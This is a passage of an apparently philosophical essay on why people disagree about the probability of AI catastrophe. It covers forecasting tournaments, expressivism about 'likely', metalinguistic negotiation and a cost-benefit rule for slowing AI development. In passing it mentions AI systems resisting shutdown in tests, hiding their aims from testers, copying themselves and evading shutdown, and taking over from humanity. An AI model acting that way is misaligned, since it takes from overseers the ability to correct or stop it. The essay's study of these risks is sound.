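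### Splitting the gap

Each overall figure depends on a credence that AI will arrive early and on two conditional credences, one in catastrophe if it does and one in catastrophe if it doesn't. To see which matters most, suppose Ben adopts some of Ana's credences and keeps the rest of his own.

| | AI arrives early | Catastrophe if early | Catastrophe if later | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
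| Ben | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Ben with Ana's timing | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Ben with Ana's conditional credences | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Ana | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

If Ben adopted Ana's timing, 6 points of the 52-point gap would close, and if he adopted her conditional credences instead, 32 would. The other 14 points would close only if he adopted both. Early arrival makes catastrophe 50 points more probable for Ana but only 15 points more probable for Ben, so timing matters more to someone who shares her conditional credences. Even if we count all 14 points as due to timing, most of the gap comes from what Ana and Ben expect to happen once such AI exists.

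Settling the timing question might widen their disagreement. If AI arrived early and there had been no catastrophe yet, Ana would move to about 0.80 and Ben to about 0.20, a gap of 60 points. If AI had not arrived by 2030, they would move to 0.30 and 0.05, and the gap would shrink to 25 points.

### Different evidence, different facts, different weights

Ana gives catastrophe a probability of 0.80 if AI arrives early and Ben gives it 0.20, possibly because they have different evidence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, defends the forecast that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will arrive by 2030. A reader called Jim objected that he uses AI at work every day and "this is not what I am seeing at all." Patel and Jim could tell each other much of what they know, but the experience of working with a tool is hard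 to pass on.

Another possibility is that Ana and Ben disagree about particular facts. Ana may think that advanced AI systems will hide their aims from testers, or that nobody could shut down a system that had copied itself to thousands of computers, while Ben thinks the opposite. These are ordinary factual disputes, even if nobody can settle them yet.

They may instead agree about what has happened so far but weigh it differently. Suppose both start with a credence of 0.20 in catastrophe if AI arrives early, or odds of 1 to 4. Both then learn that AI systems resisted shutdown in two separate tests. Ana thinks each result is four times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if none is. If she treats the results as independent, she multiplies her odds by 16, which makes them 4 to 1 and raises her credence to 0.80. Ben thinks such results are equally probable either way, so his credence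 stays at 0.20.

Some differences in weighting turn out to be disagreements about facts. Ben may think that behaviour in tests seldom carries over to ordinary use, and he and Ana could look into that. But they can't explain every difference this way. If they divide the possibilities finely enough, each one either includes a catastrophe or rules one out, so they no longer have different conditional credences to explain. They then differ only in how probable they think each possibility is, which was the original question.

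Ana and Ben may eventually run out of facts to cite and still disagree. A descriptivist can say that their evidence supports one distribution better than the other, and that at least one of them has misjudged it. An expressivist can say that they have different credences about AI, which need not involve any false belief about the evidence. The descriptivist and the expressivist can both accept everything above about the evidence and the particular facts, so they differ only over how to explain the disagreement that remains.

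### What happened when pessimists and optimists exchanged arguments

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The 169 participants included experts on particular risks and superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about short-term developments in AI.

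The later record doesn't clearly favour either the superforecasters or the experts. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They gave a 7.2% chance to the score that language models later reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the experts gave it 25%.

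*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up in which the institute brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views in April and May 2023. The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and held moderated video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

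| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction or a severe fall in population or well-being by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| The same, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

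The gap between the medians narrowed by about five points, almost entirely because concerned participants became less worried. Six of them lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI, and GPT-4 had come out only weeks before the project began. They were responding to events more than to the skeptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap either, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments well.

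As with Ana and Ben, the two groups disagreed most about what follows from powerful AI. Both were almost certain that AI would outperform people at most valuable work this century. But the skeptics thought AI would take centuries longer to displace humans as the main force in the world. Some expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, and some thought AI would need much better robots. The two groups were also much closer on severe harm within 1,000 years than on catastrophe by 2100, so part of their disagreement was about when things would go wrong.

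### How much the cruxes explained

The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts most. The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how the answer would change the disagreement in every pairing of a skeptic with a concerned participant. The table gives the figures for the median pair, using the study's aliases.

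| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Existential catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If testers don't find them | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Learning whether testers find these abilities would close the gap between Blake and Yael by about one point on average, or roughly 5%. They would probably end up closer, because both expect that testers won't find the abilities, and Yael would then worry less. If testers did find them, the two would end up further apart, though Blake would hardly move in either case.

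The 5% figure applies to one question and one pair. The answer to the same question would remove about 23% of another pair's disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues also didn't ask how people would respond to several answers at once, so the cruxes together might explain more of the disagreement than any one of them.

Probability theory also limits how far a skeptic can expect to move. People's current credence should equal the average of the credences they expect to have later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ending up above 1%, and Ben, at 0.08, can give at most a 20% chance to ending up at 0.40 or higher. So when skeptics think they are unlikely to raise their credence by much, that isn't a sign of stubbornness.

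On some cruxes, people weigh the same evidence in opposite ways. Asked how world economic growth of more than 15% in any year before 2070 would affect the risk of catastrophe, ten participants thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Optimists and pessimists were both split. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

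They also disagreed about whose opinion counts as evidence. One question was whether, by 2030, at least three of five well-known alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what people intend, would halve their own estimates of the risk. A concerned participant called Riley would have lowered their estimate from 30% to 15% if the researchers did so. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not have changed theirs. On average, learning the answer would have widened the disagreement between the median pair by about 10%.

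Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this to more general outlooks. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants were more willing to trust them, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of large mammals. Both sides could accept this history and still disagree about whether it is a good guide to AI.

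On one kind of descriptivism, "likely" describes what the speakers' combined evidence supports. The participants spent eight weeks combining their evidence, so on this view at least one group was still wrong about what it supported, even after its opponents had tried to correct it. This is possible, since people often misjudge evidence and the participants may not have shared everything they knew. The expressivist can explain the lasting dispute without such a mistake, since two people can understand each other's reasons and still have different credences. The study can't show which account is right, because people who misjudge shared evidence would give the same forecasts as people who merely start from different credences.

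### Surveys in 2025 and 2026

AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, and the institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked for the probability that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The experts answered once on the assumption that AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, and once on the assumption that it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then. Their median answers were:

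| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Ana and Ben differ in conditional credences of this kind. Suppose two people both accept the median figures for 2100, but one is certain that progress will be slow and the other that it will be rapid. Their probabilities would differ by only eight points. Someone who accepts the median figures can't reach Ana's 60% by changing her mind about speed alone, though Ana also counts losing control of the future as a catastrophe even if few people die.

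In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would increase the danger by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first, which is a belief about a specific factual question.

The panel was much more worried about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought extinction from AI much less likely than AI experts did, so people who think extinction is unlikely may still expect AI to do serious harm.

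Survey answers aren't always credences in the event itself. When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced this panel in *Introducing LEAP*, critics objected that one question asked people to predict other people's judgments about AI progress. The institute then revised the report. An answer to such a question is partly a forecast about a panel, so a person could give a high figure while doubting that the panel would be right.

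MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives results from 272 experts who used the Delphi method, in which panellists see a summary of one another's answers and then answer again. The experts thought that if things go on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so these figures can't be compared with forecasts of extinction.

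The INSEAD working paper *Why They Disagree* sorts the premises of "doomers" and "boomers" on Lex Fridman's podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Both sides want to avoid catastrophe and make AI benefit humanity. The paper traces their dispute over existential risk mainly to causal premises about how far designers can determine what a complex system will do. This fits the conditional credences, since a view about what designers can control is a view about what will happen once powerful AI exists.

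### Dates and dangers in November 2026

Public arguments about AI often combine forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive with forecasts of what it will do. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) opened the discussion by suggesting that Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years and that Ege Erdil doesn't. Kokotajlo rejected that description and claimed instead that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims they did not intend, unless AI companies slow down substantially.

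Their main disagreement was about timing. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10–20% chance that within three years AI would improve itself so fast, with no extra computing power, that years of progress would take months. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. These are probabilities of fast AI progress, not of doom. Patel also identifies a separate disagreement about how well AI systems would treat people they far outnumber and outthink. It resembles the difference between Ana's and Ben's conditional credences, and agreeing about dates wouldn't resolve it.

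Evidence can move timing forecasts quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected it soonest, had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If this evidence made Ben certain of early arrival, his credence in catastrophe would still rise only to 0.20.

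Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano described the chance that AI would take over or disempower humanity in the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if developers press ahead at full speed. If a takeover would require superintelligence, these figures imply that superintelligence, if it arrived within the year at full speed, would have a chance of more than about 30% of leading to a takeover in that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano as giving a 50% chance of disaster, with no one-year limit, if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

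| Source | Figure | Probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | 10–20% | Rapid self-improvement by AI within three years |
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% | The same |
| Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% | AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | About 33% | Superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown |
| Christiano | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover within a year |
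| Median expert on the institute's panel | 10% | AI killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100, if progress is rapid |

Only the last two rows are about catastrophe, and even these differ in the outcome, the deadline and the assumption about progress. Christiano's 10% covers a single year, so it is far more pessimistic than the panel's 10%, which covers the rest of the century.

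## Disputes over the word "likely" and over what to do

Two people can give an event the same probability and still argue about whether it is likely. Suppose Maya and Tom mean the same thing by "AI catastrophe" as Ana and Ben do, and Maya and Tom each give it a probability of 10% by 2100. Maya says, "Catastrophe is likely." Tom says, "No, it isn't." Their credences match, so they can't be disagreeing the way Ana and Ben do. The threshold for "likely" can change with the context, and Maya and Tom may be arguing about where to put it.

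### Arguing about a word by using it

*The Dynamics of Vagueness* (Barker 2002) describes two ways to use a vague word such as "tall". Someone who says "Feynman is tall" to a person who has never seen Feynman gives information about his height. But suppose a visitor at a party can see how tall Feynman is and asks what counts as tall in this country. A guest who answers "Around here, Feynman is tall" tells the visitor only that the local standard for "tall" is no higher than Feynman's height. Barker calls this second use metalinguistic because it gives information about how to use a word.

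Barker models a conversation as a set of candidates for how things are, each with a height for Feynman and a standard for "tall". If everyone knows that the standard is 180 cm, accepting "Feynman is tall" removes the candidates in which he is 179 or 177 cm. If everyone knows that he is 181 cm, it removes the candidates in which the standard is 182 or 184 cm. "Likely" can work the same way if each candidate combines a probability of catastrophe with a threshold:

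| Probability of catastrophe | Threshold for "likely" | After people accept "Catastrophe is likely" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | Remains |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | Drops out |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | Remains |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | Drops out |

When people hear doom called likely, they learn about its probability if they already agree on a threshold of 0.50, and about the threshold if they already agree on a probability of 0.10. A listener who knows neither can't tell whether the speaker has a high credence or a low threshold.

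Exact figures don't have this double effect. Barker points out that "Bill is six feet tall" reveals nothing about what counts as tall. Similarly, someone who says there is a 10% chance of catastrophe doesn't reveal whether she would call that likely.

Speakers can also argue for a standard. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) use "metalinguistic negotiation" to mean a dispute about how to use a word that people carry on by using the word. In one of their examples, Oscar and Callie have just tasted the chili they are cooking together. Oscar says that it is spicy, and Callie says that it isn't spicy at all. They may agree about exactly how it tastes. But cooks tend to stop adding spice once they agree to call a dish spicy, so both have a practical reason to care about the word.

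People also negotiate the meaning of words that have no obvious sliding scale. Callers to a sports radio programme argued over whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes, although they all knew how fast he ran. People who disagree about whether waterboarding is torture may be using different definitions. The United Nations definition covers any severe suffering inflicted to punish or to get information, while one that the US Justice Department used to follow requires pain on the level of death or organ failure. Each speaker may be saying something true in their own sense of the word, but they still disagree about which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners.

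Calling something "likely" can also have practical effects. People expect an official who calls a bridge likely to collapse this winter to close it, even if the official means a one-in-ten chance. Maya may want governments to treat AI as they would treat that bridge. Tom may worry that voters who hear "likely" will think catastrophe is more probable than not. They have good reason to argue over the word, even if they don't disagree about any further fact about AI.

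Neither Tom nor Maya can settle the argument by announcing what the word means. Barker (2013), in *Negotiating Taste*, observes that measuring someone can settle a dispute about his height, but that no speaker has special authority over the standard for "tall". Tom could remind Maya that she called a 10% chance of rain unlikely yesterday, but she could reply that standards shift from one subject to another. Barker allows that some cases have a clear answer, since anyone who denies that the tallest player in professional basketball is tall is misusing the word. Ordinary usage probably favours Tom, because few people would call a one-in-ten chance of rain likely.

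Plunkett and Sundell argue that two people can disagree without meaning the same thing by their words. Ben's natural "no" to Ana seemed to count against the simplest descriptivism, on which each describes his or her own evidence. A descriptivist could reply that they do describe different evidence and are negotiating whose evidence should count when people say "likely". This may be right about some exchanges, but it is less convincing about Ana and Ben, who could agree to count all the evidence they have shared and still expect different things to happen.

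### Taking the word out

One way to find out whether a dispute is only about a word is to stop using the word. Chalmers starts *Verbal Disputes* with William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to the far side. People argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "goes round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it and behind it. Once they distinguish these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

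Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word and asking whether the speakers can still find a real disagreement that was part of the original one. Suppose two philosophers disagree about whether free will is compatible with determinism. Without the words "free will", they may still disagree about whether anyone would be morally responsible in a deterministic world, or they may agree about everything else. If two people disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, it is hard to find any other disagreement between them once they stop using the word "planet".

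The test for arguments about AI is to replace "likely" with a number and "doom" with a definition and a deadline. The table adds Kim, who uses "doom" to mean only extinction, and Lee, who also counts permanent loss of control.

| What they say | After the substitution | What is left to argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: doom is likely. Ben: it's unlikely. | 60% and 8%, for the same outcome | How probable catastrophe is |
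| Maya: doom is likely. Tom: it isn't. | Both 10%, for the same outcome | Nothing about how probable it is |
| Kim: the chance of doom is 5%. Lee: it's 20%. | Both give 5% to extinction and 20% to extinction or loss of control | Nothing about how probable either is |
| Ana and Maya: doom is likely. | 60% and 10%, for the same outcome | How probable catastrophe is |

The last row is an example of what Chalmers calls verbal agreement, in which people's agreement on a sentence hides a difference between them. Many real disputes are partly verbal. If Kim gave extinction 2% and Lee gave it 5%, their different definitions of "doom" would explain most, but not all, of the gap between their original figures.

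The test has a limit, which Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language had only one moral word, "good", then banning it might leave people unable to state a real moral dispute. Similarly, if Ana and Ben had to give up percentages, "chance" and "credence" as well as "likely", they could still argue about what might cause a catastrophe, but they would struggle to say how their overall expectations differed, except by pointing to the bets or precautions they would take. So the test should let them keep numbers. It also doesn't settle the dispute between expressivists and descriptivists, since both sides accept that 60% and 8% conflict.

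### When speakers deny that they are arguing about words

Maya might well protest that she is talking about AI, not about what words mean. Herman Cappelen has objected that theorists who find metalinguistic negotiations everywhere must say that ordinary people are badly mistaken about their own conversations.

Plunkett and Sundell reply that people have no reliable intuitions about distinctions this fine. Oscar and Callie know that they disagree and that their disagreement affects how they season the food, and the theory is consistent with both. Plunkett and Sundell also separate the subject of a dispute from the reason for having it. Martha and George may have to choose a car and therefore argue about whether Subarus are good cars, but they are still arguing about Subarus. Similarly, Maya and Tom may be arguing about a word because they care about policy.

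Even if the argument is about a word, the two sides may have reason not to switch to "10%". Callers to a radio programme who argue over the word "athlete" are trying to influence an audience that already treats the word as praise, and they would lose that influence if they gave it up. Similarly, Maya might happily say "10%" in a seminar but insist on "likely" in a speech.

Rudolph (2023) explains in *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation* that when people are only talking past each other, their dispute ends once they notice that they mean different things, whereas a negotiation over how to use a word continues. Suppose Tom says that by "likely" he means "more probable than not". If Maya answers "Then we agree", they had only misunderstood each other. If she answers that a one-in-ten chance of losing everything ought to count as likely, they are negotiating.

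Some disputes seem to be about facts even when the speakers agree on every relevant fact they can name. Rudolph's main example is a dispute over the *New York Times Magazine*'s 1619 Project, which put slavery at the centre of American history. One essay stated that protecting slavery was one of the colonists' primary reasons for declaring independence. A group of historians called this a factual error, and defenders called it a legitimate interpretation. Rudolph assumes that both sides agreed about the views of the various colonists, and concludes that they disagreed at least partly about what it takes for something to be a primary reason of "the colonists". Since the two sides made opposite claims about what kind of dispute they were having, any theory implies that somebody was wrong about it. This weakens Cappelen's objection, at least for disputes of this kind.

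Rudolph also explains why the people who insist on facts can be partly right. Someone who knows that broccoli has no seeds and calls it a fruit anyway is choosing words badly, and others can have good reasons to reject that choice. Speakers may also intend to follow a particular usage, and what that usage is can be a matter of fact. If two people disagree about whether the Midwest includes Buffalo, and both mean the official census region, one of them is wrong. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66%. If Maya and Tom were both trying to follow that scale, Maya would have made a mistake.

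On Rudolph's account, whether "Catastrophe is likely" is about probability or about how to use the word "likely" therefore depends on what the people in the conversation have left open. Rudolph represents this with pairs of a possible world and an interpretation of the language. For "likely", an expressivist could pair each probability space with a threshold. Ana's remark to Ben then rules out some probability spaces, and Maya's remark to Tom rules out some thresholds.

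Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiations over words are neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine disputes about values. Maya and Tom's case gives this some support. Even if Maya agreed to reserve "likely" for probabilities above one half, she and Tom might still disagree about whether to slow down AI development. They could also have had that disagreement without using the word.

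### When catastrophe is likely enough to act on

A simple rule relates the probability of catastrophe to the decision to slow down. Let p be a person's credence in catastrophe if development continues at its current speed, L the loss if a catastrophe happens, r the share of the risk that slowing down would remove, and c the loss from slowing down, which might include delays to new medicines. L and c must be in the same units.

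1. If development continues, the expected loss is p × L.
2. If it slows down, the probability of catastrophe falls to p × (1 − r), and the cost c is certain. The expected loss is p × (1 − r) × L + c.
3. Slowing down is better if the second figure is smaller than the first, which is so when p × r × L is greater than c.

Dividing by r × L shows that slowing down is worth it if the credence p is greater than c ÷ (r × L). Suppose that slowing down would remove a tenth of the risk, so r = 0.1, and that L = 1,000. The threshold is then 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05 if c = 5, and 0.20 if c = 20.

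| | Credence | Expected loss avoided | If the cost is 5 | If the cost is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.60 | 60 | Slow down | Slow down |
| Maya and Tom | 0.10 | 10 | Slow down | Carry on |
| Ben | 0.08 | 8 | Slow down | Carry on |

At the lower cost, Ana and Ben want the same policy, although her credence is more than seven times his. If Maya puts the cost at 5 and Tom puts it at 20, they want different policies despite having the same credence.

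Maya and Tom could disagree about the downside for factual reasons, such as expecting different medical benefits from AI. They could also agree about all the effects but give different weight to people who are ill now. That would be a disagreement in attitude as Stevenson first described it.

The rule also suggests why they might want to use "likely" differently. With Maya's cost, any credence above 0.05 justifies slowing down, and with Tom's, only a credence above 0.20 does. If each of them uses "likely" to mean "likely enough to act on", Maya will call a 10% chance likely and Tom won't, because they disagree about the cost.

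But "likely" can't ordinarily mean this. Nobody says that rain has become less likely because umbrellas have become more expensive. If Maya took back "Catastrophe is likely" after learning that slowing down would cost 20, her listeners would assume that she had learned something reassuring about AI. She would be clearer if she said "likely enough to worry about", which separates the judgment about probability from the judgment about cost. If Ben puts the cost at 5, he can then say without contradiction that catastrophe is unlikely but likely enough to justify slowing down.

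The other two quantities matter as much as p. A person with a credence of 0.90 who thinks that slowing down would remove only a thousandth of the risk gets an expected benefit of 0.90 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 0.9, so she should carry on even if the cost is only 5. She might think that r is negative, if she expects less careful developers to take the lead. L depends partly on whether future generations count. If L were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, with r still at 0.1 and c at 20, the threshold would fall to 0.0002. The skeptics in the 2023 forecasting project, whose median was 0.12%, would then be on the same side as Ana.

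### What "ought" expresses

If "likely" expresses a credence, "We ought to slow down" may express a state of mind that combines credences with values. Yalcin's *Bayesian Expressivism* compares two ways to develop this idea. On one of them, expectation expressivism, words such as "ought" characteristically express expected utility (the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), just as "probably" expresses credence.

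Under the rule above, "We ought to slow down" expresses a state of mind in which slowing down has a higher expected value than carrying on. At a cost of 5, Ana and Ben are both in such a state, Ana by a margin of 55 and Ben by 3. So hearing Ben agree with Ana about what to do tells us very little about his credence. If Ben then learned that the cost was 20 and rejected the policy, he wouldn't have changed his mind about AI.

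The other view, plan expressivism, builds on Gibbard's model of plans. In that model, Ana and Ben agree because both have ruled out carrying on at full speed. This account is simple, but a plan alone does not capture how narrow Ben's margin is, or that his plan depends on his credence staying above 0.05. Expected value captures both. If the cost were 20 and Ben's credence rose from 0.08 to 0.25, the expected loss avoided would rise from 8 to 25, and he would come to think we ought to slow down without revising his values. Yalcin ends by asking whether and how plan expressivists could add similar structure to their view.

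People can also be unsure about values. The blog post *Noncognitivism, 'ought', and uncertainty* objects to an account on which thinking that something ought to be so means thinking it best according to certain preferences, because this leaves no room for moral uncertainty if people know what they believe. Expectation expressivism seems to face a similar problem. Maya may be unsure how much future generations matter, which is different from being unsure about AI.

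One response is to let Maya divide her confidence between possible values of L. If she gives equal weight to 1,000 and 100, slowing down avoids an expected loss of 10 or 1. The average is 5.5, just above her cost of 5. But it is hard to say what Maya is uncertain about if there is no fact about how much future people matter. The blog post tentatively proposes giving up the non-factual view of moral attitudes and letting people have credences about a moral ordering, as they do about rain. An expressivist about "likely" could accept this, since credal expressivism doesn't require expressivism about "ought".

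### Public positions and the case against using p(doom)

People with very different probabilities have publicly backed similar policies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in an April 2025 interview, calling it a wild guess. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. Under the rule, a 10–20% chance is enough to justify a ban if the ban would remove much of the risk.

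People with similar probabilities can also act differently. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly, and the company continued to build more capable models. The two men were not describing exactly the same outcome, but the difference between their figures doesn't explain why one wanted a ban and the other kept building, since Amodei's figure was higher.

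The value of r might explain it. If one company stops and its competitors carry on, the risk may hardly change. With a credence of 0.25, an L of 1,000 and an r of 0.01, stopping avoids an expected loss of only 2.5. If all the companies stopped together and r were 0.5, they would avoid an expected loss of 125. So the head of a company can refuse to stop alone and favour a joint slowdown without contradiction.

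Some critics think numbers like these shouldn't guide policy at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis. They recommend policies that make society more resilient and would help under a wide range of views about AI.

The critics can also use the rule to argue that people who agreed on an exact p(doom) could still disagree about whether to slow down. Suppose that c is 5, but that people can't narrow r down further than 0.01 to 0.5, or L further than 100 to 10,000. The threshold could then be anywhere from 5 ÷ 5,000 = 0.001 to 5 ÷ 1 = 5, which no probability can reach.

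A defender of the numbers can answer that governments have to choose some policy, and that any policy will fit some estimates of the risk better than others. The rule also doesn't require an exact credence. Ravi's range of 10% to 90% lies entirely above the threshold of 0.05, so he can favour slowing down at a cost of 5 without narrowing his range. At a cost of 20, the threshold falls inside his range, and he can't use the rule to decide. Nora has no view on how likely catastrophe is, so she can't use the rule at either cost.

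The exact probability matters much less when a measure costs little. If requiring companies to report serious incidents cost 0.1 and removed a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would be 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.01, and the probabilities that Ana, Ben, Maya and Tom give are all higher. If the reports also prevented enough ordinary accidents to offset that cost, people could support the requirement without giving any probability of catastrophe.

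## Whether a forecast of a one-off catastrophe can be correct

If "catastrophe is likely" states no fact, then no fact determines whether Ana is right about AI in the way that the number of ships determines whether Cleopatra was right about the fleets. Yet people call forecasts good or bad, and Ana thinks that Ben is wrong, not merely that he feels differently, so an expressivist has to explain what she means by "wrong".

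### Closeness to the outcome

A credence can be close to the truth or far from it even if expressing it is not stating a fact. The Brier score measures this distance by counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and squaring the difference between that number and the credence. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1.

| | If catastrophe comes | If it does not | Average that Ana expects | Average that Ben expects |
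|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (0.60) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Ben (0.08) | 0.85 | 0.006 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The last two columns show the average of the possible scores, weighted first by Ana's credences and then by Ben's. Each expects to do better than the other. This is true of any two people with different credences because, under the Brier score, everyone expects their own credence to score best. So neither Ana nor Ben can use the score to persuade the other in advance.

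Philosophers have built a theory of rational belief on measures like this. Ohio State University (2026) describes epistemic utility theory as a prominent branch of formal epistemology that treats accuracy as a kind of utility, and lists accuracy-based arguments that credences should obey the probability calculus. Expressivists can accept all this, because the score requires only a fact about whether a catastrophe happens, not a further fact about whether one is likely.

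But a good score doesn't show that a credence was reasonable. Suppose someone is certain that a fair die will land on six, and it does. She scores 0, which is better than the 0.69 scored by someone who gave six a credence of 1/6, but her certainty was still unreasonable. Similarly, if a catastrophe happened, Ana would have been more accurate than Ben, but Ben might have judged well on what he had read.

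Forecasts are usually scored over many events. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated events a 60% chance, about sixty of them should happen. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way because humanity has only one future. In the 2022 tournament, the experts put the chance of extinction at 3% and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. To tell from outcomes alone which figure was better, we would need something like a hundred planets in our position, and we would expect about three extinctions at the experts' figure and fewer than one at the superforecasters'.

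Extinction would also leave nobody to score the forecast. A forecaster who cared only about scores that somebody would survive to record should give extinction a probability of 0, whatever she believed. Loss of control is different, since people might survive to notice it. Ana and Ben set no deadline, so nobody could ever confirm that the catastrophe won't happen.

### What nearer questions can test

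Ana and Ben can at least score their forecasts of early AI. If it arrives before 2030, Ana's 0.60 scores 0.16 and Ben's 0.20 scores 0.64. If it doesn't, they score 0.36 and 0.04. But most of the gap between them comes from what they expect to happen once such AI exists, which these scores don't measure.

Results from the 2022 tournament have the same limitation. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Over four such questions about AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The experts were more worried about extinction too, but across all 38 resolved questions, which included energy and weapons, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their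 forecasts of long-term risk. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Such rules do well when most things change slowly, but they are little help in forecasting an unprecedented event.

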